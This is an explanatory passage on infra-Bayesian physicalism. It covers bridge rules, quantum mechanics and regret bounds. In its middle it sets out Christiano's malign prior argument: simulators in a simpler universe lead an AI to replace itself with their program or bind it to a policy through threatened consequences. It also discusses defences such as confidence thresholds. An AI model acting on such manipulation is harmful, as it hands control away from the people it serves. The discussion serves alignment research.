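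The same thing can happen when the agent learns more about physics. Suppose a hypothesis describes a sealed box only as "a box", whatever some program outputs. Under the conservative transform, the program is not running. A finer hypothesis distinguishes a box with a 0 written inside from a box with a 1. In it, the number always matches the program's output, so the program is certainly running. The finer hypothesis is consistent with everything in the coarser description of the box, but the two conclusions about the program contradict each other. Kosoy and Appel wanted to allow for this kind of discovery in 2021, when they let any program be running unseen.

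An agent's prior can reduce this problem. If the program is a suffering person's, and the agent gives a probability of 0.99 to the coarse hypothesis and 0.01 to the fine one, its expected loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The agent can then weigh hidden suffering against other risks. But this works only if the prior includes the fine hypothesis, because an agent that considers only boxes without contents will be certain that nobody is suffering inside them.

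That certainty weakens infra-Bayesianism's main protection. Normally, an agent that plans with a vague hypothesis can be sure that its expected loss under any more detailed version will be no higher than the worst case it planned for. With the 2021 transform, this remains true of beliefs about which programs run, because a more detailed version can only remove possibilities. With the 2025 transform, the agent might plan for a loss of 0 under the vague hypothesis and have an expected loss of 10 under a more detailed one. This is a considerable drawback because an agent that is smaller than its universe has to rely on vague hypotheses.

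The 2021 warning about the easy way out, keeping only the maximal contributions, had two parts. Ogren's counterexample confirms that this breaks the rule about more informative hypotheses, but whether it also damages learning remains open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole now that monotonicity is "resolved", but it does not show that its agents can learn despite the counterexample.

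Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle is still partly true of learning, even though it no longer restricts what an agent can value. An agent can learn that a program is running, for example by finding a machine that displays the output. It cannot confidently learn that a program is not running, because the program could be running on a machine outside the places it knows to search. Under the revised theory, an agent can be certain that a program is not running, but that certainty comes from its hypothesis, not from evidence. Kosoy expects this to limit the guarantees anyone can prove about what physicalist agents learn.

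## Does it help against the faults of Cartesian agents?

Kosoy and Appel designed physicalist agents to avoid the faults of Cartesian ones. They also checked that the new theory gives the same answers as the old one when an agent really is separate from its environment.

### When there really is a boundary

In the simplest version of this check, the only programs considered are the agent's own code run on each possible history. A computational universe is then a policy, and a physical state is a destiny. For each policy, the Cartesian environment determines a belief about which destiny will follow. The physicalist hypothesis combines these beliefs with total uncertainty about the policy.

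Suppose a light turns red with probability 0.3 or green with probability 0.7, and the agent then goes left or right. Its loss is 0 for going left on red, 2 for going right on green, and 10 otherwise. For a Cartesian agent, the policy "left on red, right on green" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

In the physicalist version, the state "red, left" is compatible with every policy that goes left on red, whatever it does on green. The members of the largest possible α agree about red and disagree about green, so the universe runs the agent's code on "red" and need not run it on "green". The agent has one life, with a loss of 0. By the same reasoning, "green, right" gives one life with a loss of 2, and the expected loss is again 1.4. The 2021 transform also allows the code to run on the other colour. But the selfish loss function counts only the best-off copy, so an extra copy never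 raises the loss. The worst case is still 1.4. The 2025 transform keeps only the largest α here, so the agreement no longer depends on how the agent values extra copies.

Kosoy and Appel prove this agreement for every environment in which a policy affects the chance of a destiny only through the actions it takes in that destiny. Predictors break this condition. Suppose the predictor Omega fills a transparent box only if the agent's code, run on the input "full box", takes that box alone. An empty box then rules out every policy that would have taken the full box alone. The code's output on "full box" is then the same in every member of α, so the code is running on that input too. Unlike a Cartesian agent, a selfish physicalist agent therefore counts this simulated life as well as its own.

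Kosoy and Appel hope to restore the agreement in some of these cases. If Omega stops the simulation once it has its prediction, the selfish loss function scores the simulated life as if it had continued in the worst possible way. The simulated copy should therefore not be the best-off one, and the agent can ignore it.

They also prove a version for agents with a computer that can run other programs. The Cartesian hypothesis is now a joint belief about destinies and the outputs of these programs. The proof assumes that the other programs are not entangled with the agent's code, meaning that the belief about their outputs is the same for every policy and every policy remains possible whatever they output. The proof does not determine which of the other programs are running, only that the answer lies somewhere between all of them and none. This is enough for a selfish loss, which depends only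 on the histories on which the agent's code is running. At both extremes, these are exactly the histories that occur. If the agent uses the computer to run its own code on an invented history, the assumption of no entanglement fails, and a physicalist agent should expect to experience that history as well.

The check shows that a physicalist agent does no worse than a Cartesian agent in situations that suit the Cartesian one, but not that it does better anywhere else. Kosoy and Appel had not proved that it learns faster, so they base their case for an advantage on the length of its hypotheses.

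### How much a bridge rule costs

A sceptic can reply that a bridge rule adds little to the agent's prediction error. Suppose it takes 300 bits to pick out the agent's computer in the universe and translate its physical states into observations. The bound on Bayesian prediction implies that this adds at most 300 bits to the agent's total logarithmic loss over its life. Assigning probability one half to something that then happens adds one bit of loss, so 300 bits is the loss from predicting 300 fair coin flips. A camera supplies that much data in a fraction of a second. Kosoy and Appel accept that a bridge rule is short compared with a full description of the state of the universe, although they expect it to be longer than the laws of physics.

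They answer that the bound applies to prediction, while an agent also has to act. In their example, an agent must enter a password. It gets a reward for the right password and otherwise gets nothing and can try again. A password of n binary digits takes only n bits to describe, but there are 2^n possibilities. The agent needs about half a million tries on average for 20 digits and about half a trillion for 40, although the description is only twice as long.

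The agent predicts very well throughout. When k passwords remain, it gives failure a probability of (k − 1)/k, and it is nearly always right. Its logarithmic losses up to and including the first success add up to exactly n bits, no matter how many tries it takes. An agent can therefore meet the bound on prediction and still take exponentially long to act well.

This shows that the sceptic's bound does not guarantee fast learning, but not that bridge rules are slow to learn. Trying a wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas every camera frame contains evidence about where the camera is and how it works. Learning most of a bridge rule is probably more like learning about the camera than like guessing the password.

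Kosoy and Appel's other answer concerns the few hypotheses that remain after the data have ruled out the obvious failures. These all predict well, so new data separate them slowly, and in the meantime their relative weights depend on their lengths. A handicap of 300 bits corresponds to only a small number of mistakes, but it makes the true hypothesis 2^300 times less probable than a rival without the handicap, which matters if the rival is dangerous.

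A physicalist agent avoids the handicap because it knows which program it is. In Kosoy's example, a Cartesian agent, which lacks this knowledge, considers its observations about as likely to come from a random clump of dust in outer space as from a robot, because locating either one takes a similar number of bits.

The same knowledge helps protect the agent from hypotheses in which physics changes when a towel covers its camera. A physicalist hypothesis of this kind must either describe the camera physically or refer to the agent's program with "all black" as its input. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the reference adds about as many bits as the agent's source code contains, so the protection is stronger for agents with longer code.

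### Simulators in a simpler universe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's simplicity prior contains dangerous rivals of this kind. People call this the malign prior argument. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains it at greater length, and Kosoy went through a version of it with Filan.

The argument starts with a universe that has simple laws and contains intelligent beings who want to influence other universes, including ours. They work out that people here are building a powerful AI, and they simulate what it observes. They write the simulated observations into whatever part of their own world is easiest to describe, such as their equivalent of the spins of electrons.

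The AI now has two explanations for everything it has seen. It may be in an ordinary universe, where its observations come from a camera that is hard to describe in terms of physics, or its observations may come from the simulators' record, which is easy to describe. The table gives illustrative description lengths in bits.

| Part of the hypothesis | Ordinary universe | Simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
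| Laws of physics | 500 | 480 |
| Where and how to read off the observations | 300 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 700 |

The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2^100 (about 10^30) times greater. The simulators copy our world accurately, so both hypotheses predict the same observations, and evidence does not reduce this ratio. The AI becomes practically certain that it is in the simulation.

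The simulators can then choose when their simulation will diverge from our world. For example, they arrange for something wonderful to happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a program they designed, and something terrible if it does not. The AI makes the replacement. The wonderful event does not happen in our world, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but their program is already in control.

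Filan described a variant that the AI can never refute. The simulators arrange terrible consequences for any departure from a certain policy, so the AI never departs from it and never discovers that the threat was empty. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes predictions is also vulnerable, because the simulators can have it output a prediction that irreversibly affects the people who read it.

The attack works because of the AI's special position. An ordinary hypothesis needs many bits to specify that the observations come from this AI and not from a clump of dust, because that fact is arbitrary. Under the simulation hypothesis, the fact has a reason, because simulators would choose to simulate a powerful decision-maker. Kosoy compares the AI to a godlike being whom wizards have summoned to save their world. The being might well conclude that someone is simulating it, but a milkmaid in the same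 world would not, because no one would go to such trouble to deceive her.

### Doubts about the argument

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* describes a difficulty for simulators inside a computable universe. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so the simulators cannot work out what an AI that used it would do. They could study an AI that used a practical approximation. But a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that computes a whole universe to predict one camera's images is extremely slow. The simulators' universe would therefore have little weight in any prior that they could analyse.

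A reply beneath that essay argues that the simulators do not need exact calculations, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of it. Kosoy similarly argues that the AI only has to reason about what the simulators would probably do, which may take little computation, and does not have to run their universe. According to Kosoy, the attack requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to think about other universes. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

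Others dispute the number of bits. Christiano defended the argument in an exchange beneath *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*. He imagines a civilisation that discovers its physics is a very small computer program and suspects that it exists only as a hypothesis in someone else's prior. It devotes a tiny part of its resources to influencing that person. If the probability that it makes the attempt is only 1%, the penalty to its hypothesis is just 7 bits.

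The essay objects that such a civilisation cannot know which part of its world the outside observer reads, so it must guess, and wrong guesses may lose the bits it saves elsewhere. Christiano replies that the civilisation can write its message in many places at once, for example in extremely energetic collisions, enormous structures and vast numbers of cameras. He thinks far more of the possible reading rules would pick up one of these than would pick up a particular camera on Earth.

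But the honest hypothesis can also use a shortcut. It can specify a data stream that matters to some important decision, instead of giving the camera's exact position. The essay's preliminary estimate is that looking for the simulators' messages is only 8 to 15 bits simpler than this. The simulators' advantage would then be a factor of about 250 to 33,000, rather than 10^30. Neither figure comes from an actual program, so the size of the advantage remains a matter of judgement.

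In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly accepts the argument after years of scepticism. Wyeth had earlier objected that if Solomonoff induction gives a simulation hypothesis substantial probability, perhaps we should too. Wyeth now thinks that Solomonoff induction gives it more probability than we should, because its prior does not account for the fact that it is running on a computer. It therefore assigns too little probability to its observations coming from a robot, which makes far-fetched explanations seem more likely by comparison.

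Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the attack depends on many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have huge computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. Our universe must be computable, and we must be able to reason about theirs.

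Wyeth also argues that the AI should give the simulators less weight over time, because each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them. There are only so many short descriptions, so moments that have one must eventually become rare, and the AI should learn that nobody is going to interfere. But this could take many years. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggests that simulators could also restart their simulations from the current state of our world, so that an uneventful past would not count against them.

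### What physicalism changes

Without bridge rules, the second row of the table disappears. The simulators' hypothesis is then only 20 bits shorter than the ordinary one, which gives it an advantage of a factor of about a million instead of 10^30. The remaining 20 bits come from simpler laws of physics, which scientists would count in a theory's favour.

The difference matters for a defence called a confidence threshold. Suppose the AI takes an irreversible step only if the step is safe under every hypothesis with at least a billionth of the leading hypothesis's weight. If the leading hypothesis is 100 bits ahead of the true one, the true hypothesis falls far below this threshold and the AI ignores it. If the lead is only 20 bits, the true hypothesis is above the threshold, and the AI won't take a step that is unsafe under it. Lowering the threshold far enough to protect a Cartesian agent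 would not work, because almost every step would then be unsafe under some hypothesis and the AI would never act.

A billion is about 2^30, so this defence works only if the true hypothesis is within 30 bits of the leader. One critic doubted that removing bridge rules is enough to ensure this. Kosoy answered that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what the simulators could explain about those. Kosoy thinks it would be reasonable to believe in the simulators if they did explain something, such as the exact value of the fine-structure constant.

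However, the physicalist decision rule also favours hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely, and this may help the simulators. Suppose the agent's code has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of running in the ordinary universe, because intelligent life rarely evolves there, while the simulators are certain to run it. This adds about 10 bits to their lead and brings the total to the limit of 30.

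Simulation attacks remain possible, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. The fair definition does not stop simulators who run the agent's code from the first step. These simulators can threaten or reward a physicalist agent by changing what they compute.

Kosoy's conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree would provide a stronger defence. In the malign prior argument, a user and an AI have the same evidence from different positions, but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation. If the conjecture is true and both reason as physicalists, the AI will believe in the simulators only if the user would too. The user might still be wrong, but the AI would have no private reason to betray them. Kosoy has not yet proved the conjecture or stated it precisely. It would also have to cover a human user, who is at best an approximate physicalist.

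### Could AIXI learn to be a physicalist?

Designers may not need to build physicalism into an agent. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable way of predicting observations. For a selfish agent, physicalist reasoning amounts to a Cartesian prior with an unusual structure, so it seems AIXI could learn it from experience.

Kosoy and Appel reply that a description of this unusual prior must include the agent's source code, which AIXI does not have. A computable agent has source code, but a high score on a measure of intelligence like g requires long code. If the shortest version of the code has 10,000 bits, a Cartesian agent gives physicalism a prior weight of about 2^(−10,000), and may need a lot of data to overcome such a low weight.

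The sceptic's reply about bridge rules applies here too, since 10,000 bits is not much data for a predictor. But a bad prior can harm an agent for much longer than it harms a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad prior, and can keep its initial bias indefinitely. One such prior gives some weight to every computable environment, as Solomonoff's does, but makes all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. So AIXI may never act on physicalism, even though physicalism has some weight in its prior. The paper notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem.

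The same obstacle exists in the other direction. To turn a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis, as in the consistency check, we must refer to the agent's code. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore gives little weight to the possibility that it is separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of a hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, so that mentioning the code adds almost no length. For selfish agents, this would give the two views roughly equal weight. The definition would refer to itself, but they expect quining could deal with this.

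In the interview with Filan, Kosoy conceded that a Cartesian agent might discover physicalism if it had a computer. The agent could learn that a short program on that computer behaves the way the agent does, and then use that program to look for itself in the universe. In Kosoy's toy example, AIXI has a computer with a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. On such a machine AIXI is a short program, so the physicalist hypothesis is short too. Kosoy still thinks it would help to build agents that are physicalists from the start. Even if that made no practical difference, anyone analysing a Cartesian agent would need to know that it might end up with physicalist beliefs.

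Kosoy has also suggested, with less confidence, that a Cartesian agent could learn physicalism through a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. The hypothesis would try to predict well in order to gain weight. It would have to be simpler than the agent that contains it, so it would reason less well. Kosoy speculates that people reason about physics in this way, which might explain why science took so long to develop. This might avoid the danger from the simulators, but the inner agent would have its own goals, which might be just as harmful.

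### Recent alternatives

Other researchers have tried to put the agent inside its world without changing what its hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter consider their version of AIXI, joint AIXI, the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent. Because it predicts its own actions as well as its observations, it can learn about its own behaviour. But it chooses its actions by calculating which is best, not by drawing them from its own predictions, so its behaviour is harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe.

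Joint AIXI's hypotheses are still about one agent's actions and observations, so a theory of physics would need a bridge rule to count as one of them. Simulators could exploit this need as before. But joint AIXI is closer to existing theory, which is why Wyeth and Hutter could already prove some results about what it learns.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concentrates on learning among several agents, where an agent must account for others that use a similar policy. Kosoy does not think this problem requires physicalism. When Filan asked about games in which players can read each other's source code, Kosoy said that Cartesian agents with infra-Bayesian beliefs would probably be enough for a first analysis. Physicalism becomes important for stranger cases, such as bargaining between agents in different universes. A theory of learning among agents could therefore succeed without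 dealing with bridge rules.

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller questions the physicalist approach more directly. Usually, he says, we predict an observation by finding our location in a model of the world, working out how the world will change, and reading off what will happen at our location. He argues that this is not always possible. In one of his examples, a machine makes two identical copies of a person called Freya. A complete description of the experiment contains both copies but no probability for what Freya will see next. Müller therefore starts with what an observer should expect and treats the objective world as secondary.

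Infra-Bayesian physicalism has the same gap. Kosoy and Appel can reply that an agent doesn't need such a probability to act, since it chooses a policy by the loss that results from all its copies. This is enough for an agent that only makes decisions, but it doesn't answer Freya's question.

Müller's argument also covers experiments with several observers. Each observer may predict their own observations well even though no single probability distribution describes all their observations together. In his main example, from quantum mechanics, one observer performs an experiment on another.

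## Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for infra-Bayesian physicalism because the theory's hypotheses are beliefs about complete states of the world. Quantum mechanics instead gives a wave function, which changes over time by a fixed equation, and rules for predicting one measurement at a time. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that a good solution to naturalized induction should also clear up the long-standing confusion about what these rules mean, and sketched a way to apply the theory to quantum mechanics. In 2024 *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* worked out the idea for a toy system. Some of the hoped-for results turned out to be false, but weaker versions of them are true.

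### What quantum theory leaves open

An observable is a quantity that someone could measure, such as an electron's position or its spin along some axis. The wave function is a vector with a component for each possible result of the measurement. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared length of its component. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement collapses the wave function, leaving only the component that matches the result.

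The status of the Born rule is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* describes the QBists, who regard the rule as a norm that a wise agent should follow and not as a law of nature. On either view, the rule gives probabilities for the outcomes of only one measurement at a time. Nobody can measure an electron's exact position and exact momentum together, and quantum mechanics gives no probability for a pair of such values.

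In a review posted beneath *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy argues that none of the main interpretations gives an agent all it needs to make decisions. The Copenhagen interpretation predicts the agent's own observations, but doesn't let the agent compute its expected loss when that loss depends on things it will never observe. The many-worlds interpretation drops collapse, so every result occurs in some branch of the wave function, and it is unclear why an agent should expect to see one branch rather than another. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds definite particle positions, which the wave function guides. Every observation must then depend on positions alone, and the theory needs a preferred frame of reference, which conflicts with special relativity.

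A reader's reply to the review defends many worlds by arguing that the Born rule already gives the branches weights. The reader concedes that this is less clear once the branches have decohered, so that they can no longer interfere with one another.

### Giving every observable a value

The physicalist construction gives every observable a value, whether or not anyone measures it. The Born rule gives the probabilities of each observable's possible values, and the agent is totally uncertain about how the values of different observables are correlated.

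Suppose an electron's spin is "up" along one axis with probability 0.5 and "right" along another with probability 0.85. The probability of "up and right" can then be anything from 0.35 to 0.5, and the belief includes every joint distribution consistent with these two probabilities. Such a belief is never empty, because it always includes the distribution in which the two values are independent.

Kosoy considers this natural because quantum mechanics has no rule for the missing correlations. But the construction also leaves open some correlations that quantum mechanics determines. If two quantities can be measured together, the construction treats their joint measurement as a separate observable. It gives this observable the correct probabilities but doesn't require its value to match the values of the two individual observables.

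The agent in the toy system consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, the tape records an observation of the environment and the action the policy prescribes, and the action then changes the environment. The joint wave function of the tape and environment never collapses, so after a few steps the tape is in a superposition, a combination of several different records.

Here, a computational universe y is a policy, and the agent is totally uncertain about which policy it follows. A physical state x gives the value of every observable of the tape and environment at every time. Because there are infinitely many observables, the construction applies the bridge transform to each finite list of them and keeps only the beliefs that the transform allows for every list. By the refinement property of the 2021 transform, a longer list can lower but never raise the highest probability that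 a program is not running.

### One qubit and two copies of the agent

The probability that the code runs on a history can differ from the probability that the Copenhagen interpretation gives to observing that history, although the simplest hope was that the two would be equal. One qubit, a quantum system with two basic states called 0 and 1, is enough for a counterexample.

Suppose the qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The agent measures it and then goes left or right, and neither move affects the qubit. There are four policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the action after seeing 0. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent sees 0 with probability 1/2.

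Under the policy LL, the highest probability that the code is not running on 0 would also be 1/2 if the tape were the only observable. But there is another observable, a yes-no question about the tape and the qubit together.

| Result | Probability under LL | Under RL | Under RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

We can check these numbers by writing the wave function as four amplitudes, one for each possible record: "0, left", "0, right", "1, left" and "1, right". Policy LL gives (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2, RL gives (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 and RR gives (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. The answer "yes" corresponds to the vector (3, −1, 1, 1)/√12. To find its probability, we multiply each amplitude by the matching entry of this vector, add the products and square the sum. For LL this gives (4/√24)² = 2/3. For RL and RR, the −1 cancels a 1 and the result is 0. This cancellation is called interference,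 and it does not happen in an ordinary coin toss.

The answer "yes" never occurs under a policy that goes right after seeing 0. If the answer is "yes", then, α cannot contain RL or RR, so every policy in α goes left on 0 and the code is running on that input. Under LL, the answer is "yes" with probability 2/3. The probability that the code is not running on 0 is therefore at most 1/3, compared with 1/2 under the Copenhagen interpretation.

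A second hope was that only one copy of the agent exists, so the code never runs on both 0 and 1. Another observable has a result that is certain under LL, has probability 1/4 under each of LR and RL, and is impossible under RR. If the code is not running on both inputs, α must contain at least one of LR, RL and RR. The probability of this is at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2, so both copies run with probability at least 1/2.

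With all observables included, the highest probability that the code is not running on 0 falls to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13. The probability that it is not running on 1 has the same upper limit, so both copies run with probability at least 0.73.

### How far apart the two accounts can be

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the disagreement has limits. Let an event be any set of complete histories, let P be its Copenhagen probability, and let N be the highest probability that no copy of the agent observes it. Then

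1 − √(1 − (1 − P)²) ≤ N ≤ 1 − P.

| Copenhagen probability P | Lowest possible N | Highest possible N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The tape sets the upper limit on N. It records the event with probability P, and whenever it does, the code has run on it. Adding other observables can only lower N further.

For the lower limit, we compare the agent's policy with one that takes different actions only within the event. The two resulting wave functions share the part where the event does not happen. For any measurement, quantum theory limits the total variation distance between the two distributions of results to √(1 − (1 − P)²). As in the lamp example, the remaining overlap can count as "not running". Correlations between observables are unrestricted, so a single belief can have this overlap for all of them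 at once.

These limits make the theory consistent with ordinary statistics. Suppose an agent measures 1,000 qubits, each in an equal superposition. The Copenhagen probability of seeing fewer than 400 zeros is about one in ten billion. The theory allows a belief in which the probability that any copy of the agent sees so few zeros is at most about one in 70,000. This bound is far larger than the Copenhagen probability, but still small enough for the agent to trust its experiments.

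The theorem is about the probability that no copy of the agent observes an event, rather than the probability that some copy does, because the highest value of the latter is always 1. This is because the 2021 transform always allows for every program to be running. Kosoy's review describes the result as showing that only some branches run, with well-defined probabilities. That is true of the beliefs in which as little as possible is running, but the transform always allows beliefs in which more is running.

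In the Copenhagen interpretation, a history that stops early has the same probability as all its continuations together. But under the physicalist account, the code can be more likely to run on the incomplete history than on any continuation of it, as if some branches disappeared.

### Losses in the long run

A selfish agent with the 2021 loss function counts only its best-off copy, so extra copies make its prospects look better. Suppose that in the qubit example the loss is 0 if the agent sees 0 and 1 if it sees 1. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the expected loss is 0.5. The physicalist loss is 1 only if the agent's code is not running on 0, so the worst-case expected loss is about 0.13.

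Repeating the measurement leaves the qubit in the state observed in the first measurement. The first result therefore determines the total loss, and the gap between the two accounts grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The outcome is different if the agent can get out of a bad state. Suppose one action rotates the qubit so that the next measurement is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and the other leaves it unchanged. The best Copenhagen policy is to rotate after seeing 1 and do nothing after seeing 0. The expected number of 1s is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so the total loss is about 1 however long the agent lives. A physicalist agent can therefore gain very little from counting only its luckiest copy.

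The general theorem requires that each observation leave the environment in one definite state, and that the agent can reach every such state from every other with nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the difference between the lowest achievable losses under the two accounts grows more slowly than the number of steps. The proof uses the limits on N. Over a long life, any policy is very unlikely to get an average loss well below the best achievable one, so the agent must consider it possible that no copy does so.

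A policy that is best under one account is also nearly best under the other in the long run. This holds even if the first observation permanently confines the agent to one group of states, although the expected losses may then differ, as they do for the qubit that nobody rotates.

### Wigner's friend

The two accounts imply different choices when one observer performs an experiment on another. In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend inside a sealed laboratory measures a particle's spin, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, friend included. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner's 2019 version by letting the friend act on what she sees.

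Suppose the particle starts in an equal superposition of up and down. The friend sees its spin and presses button 1 or button 2. Wigner's measurement has three possible results. "Plus" corresponds to an equal superposition of the records "up, button 1" and "down, button 1". "Minus" corresponds to the same two records with opposite signs. "Other" covers every record with button 2. Let the friend's loss be 0 if Wigner gets "plus", 10 if he gets "minus" and 1 if he gets "other".

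| The friend's policy | Expected loss if her measurement causes a collapse | Expected loss without collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Always press 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Always press 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the friend's measurement causes a collapse, the laboratory contains only one of the two records. Wigner then gets "plus" or "minus" with equal probability if she presses button 1, so she should press button 2. Without a collapse, always pressing button 1 produces the superposition for which Wigner is certain to get "plus". A policy that presses a different button for each spin has an expected loss of 3 whether or not there is a collapse.

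The physicalist friend always presses button 1. Under that policy, Wigner's code is certain to run on "plus", and every other policy has a higher loss. The theory thus determines what the friend should do in a situation where the friend and Wigner might otherwise use different probabilities. But button 1 is also the right choice under many worlds or any other theory without collapse, so the example favours physicalism only over theories in which the friend's measurement causes a collapse.

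The reader who defended many worlds also doubts that the Copenhagen interpretation has a problem here, because Wigner and the friend disagree only about when the collapse occurred, not about any result that either of them has measured. That is true of their records, but the friend has to press a button before Wigner measures anything, and her choice depends on when she thinks the collapse occurs. A supporter of the Copenhagen interpretation could place the collapse at Wigner's measurement and press button 1, but would need a rule for placing it there.

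Kosoy expects physicalist agents always to have consistent expectations in such cases. So far this is a conjecture with one worked example behind it.

### One world or many

In 2022 Kosoy expected the construction to describe a single world, telling Filan that "there's no multiverse here" because every observable has one value. An agent that plans for the worst case acts as if the universe ran as few programs as it could while obeying the Born rule. More than one copy of a person would exist only after strange experiments, such as taking the place of Schrödinger's cat.

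The qubit example shows that an agent can have two copies after one ordinary measurement. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore calls the resulting interpretation a form of many-worlds, but one that assigns probabilities to sets of branches. In a later review, Kosoy accepts that several copies can coexist.

The earlier expectation may still be nearly right for realistic agents. The paper suggests that exact agreement with the Copenhagen probabilities may return as the number of possible actions grows, and that the extra copies may disappear too. The yes-no observable from the qubit example gives some support for this. With n possible actions, the best observable of that kind gives "yes" with probability n/(2n − 1). This is 2/3 for two actions and about 0.53 for ten, and it approaches the Copenhagen value of 1/2 as n grows. Other observables might show larger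 deviations, so a proof would have to cover them all.

The construction also assumes the Born rule, which is part of what many physicists would like to explain. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, had already combined a criterion for when physical systems implement computations with a version of many worlds. For Mallah, the central problem is to derive the Born rule from the wave function and computationalism. Success would strongly support many worlds, and a clear failure would call for new physics or a new philosophy of mind. Kosoy's construction cannot supply that support, because it applies the Born rule to every observable from the start. It does show that the bridge transform approximately preserves the rule when turning physical probabilities into probabilities about which copies run. Kosoy was unsure beforehand whether this would work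 at all.

It is unclear whether the resulting world is local, meaning that no influence travels faster than light. Bell's theorem shows that no local theory with a single set of definite results can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. In 2022 Kosoy called the construction "absolutely not local" but thought it respected special relativity. Kosoy later commented that Bell's argument assumes ordinary probabilities and one world, while this construction has imprecise probabilities and several copies. The construction might therefore be local in some sense, though Kosoy sees no strong reason to believe so.

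### What the toy model leaves out

The model assumes a division of the universe into an agent and an environment, and specifies directly how the wave function depends on the agent's policy, so it does not test whether an agent can find itself in a quantum world. In a full physicalist hypothesis, a "theory of origin" would have to link the agent to the physics. The only programs the model considers are the agent's own code on different inputs. The toy agent also cannot choose what to measure, as real experimenters do.

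All these results use the 2021 transform. Kosoy's review says that someone still needs to recheck them for the 2025 version, and nobody appears to have published such a check. The check may not be routine, because the proofs rely on adding observables never making the result less informative, and the 2025 transform lacks this property. An agent might be certain that a copy is not running if it considers only the tape, but certain that the copy is running if it considers more observables. The results about losses would also depend on how the designers chose to count copies, since the 2025 version no longer requires the agent to count only the luckiest one.

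## What can such an agent learn?

The agent in the quantum model starts out knowing exactly how its world works. A real agent would have to learn this, and nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent can.

### Regret

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, which is its expected total loss minus the expected total loss of someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start and followed the best policy. Suppose a patient takes one of two tablets each day for 100 days, and each headache counts as a loss of 1. The chance of a headache is 0.2 with tablet A and 0.5 with tablet B. A doctor who knew these chances would always prescribe A, for an expected loss of 20. A doctor who prescribes B for ten days and A for the other 90 has an expected loss of 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.2 = 23, so the regret is 3.

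A regret bound is a guarantee that regret stays below some limit, whichever hypothesis in a given class is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a standard algorithm that makes an optimistic estimate of each option and takes the option with the best estimate. The agent then either does well, because the estimate was right, or gets information that corrects it. For k options and losses between 0 and 1, the regret after N rounds is at most 4√(kN ln N) + 1.5k. The table gives this limit for two options.

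| Rounds | Limit on total regret | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,720 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 0.021 |
| 100,000,000 | 243,000 | 0.0024 |

The limit per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent does almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis only restricts how the world can behave, so regret compares the agent's loss with the smallest expected loss that a policy can guarantee under the true hypothesis. In the umbrella example, rain without an umbrella is a loss of 10, and carrying one is a loss of 4. If the chance of rain never exceeds 0.2, the smallest guaranteed loss is 2 a day, from leaving the umbrella at home. Under the weaker hypothesis that the chance never exceeds 0.5, the smallest guaranteed loss is 4, from carrying it. In a dry climate both hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in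 *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis achieves about the lowest loss that can be guaranteed under any true one. Its average loss here must fall to about 2 or less, even though it plans for the worst case.

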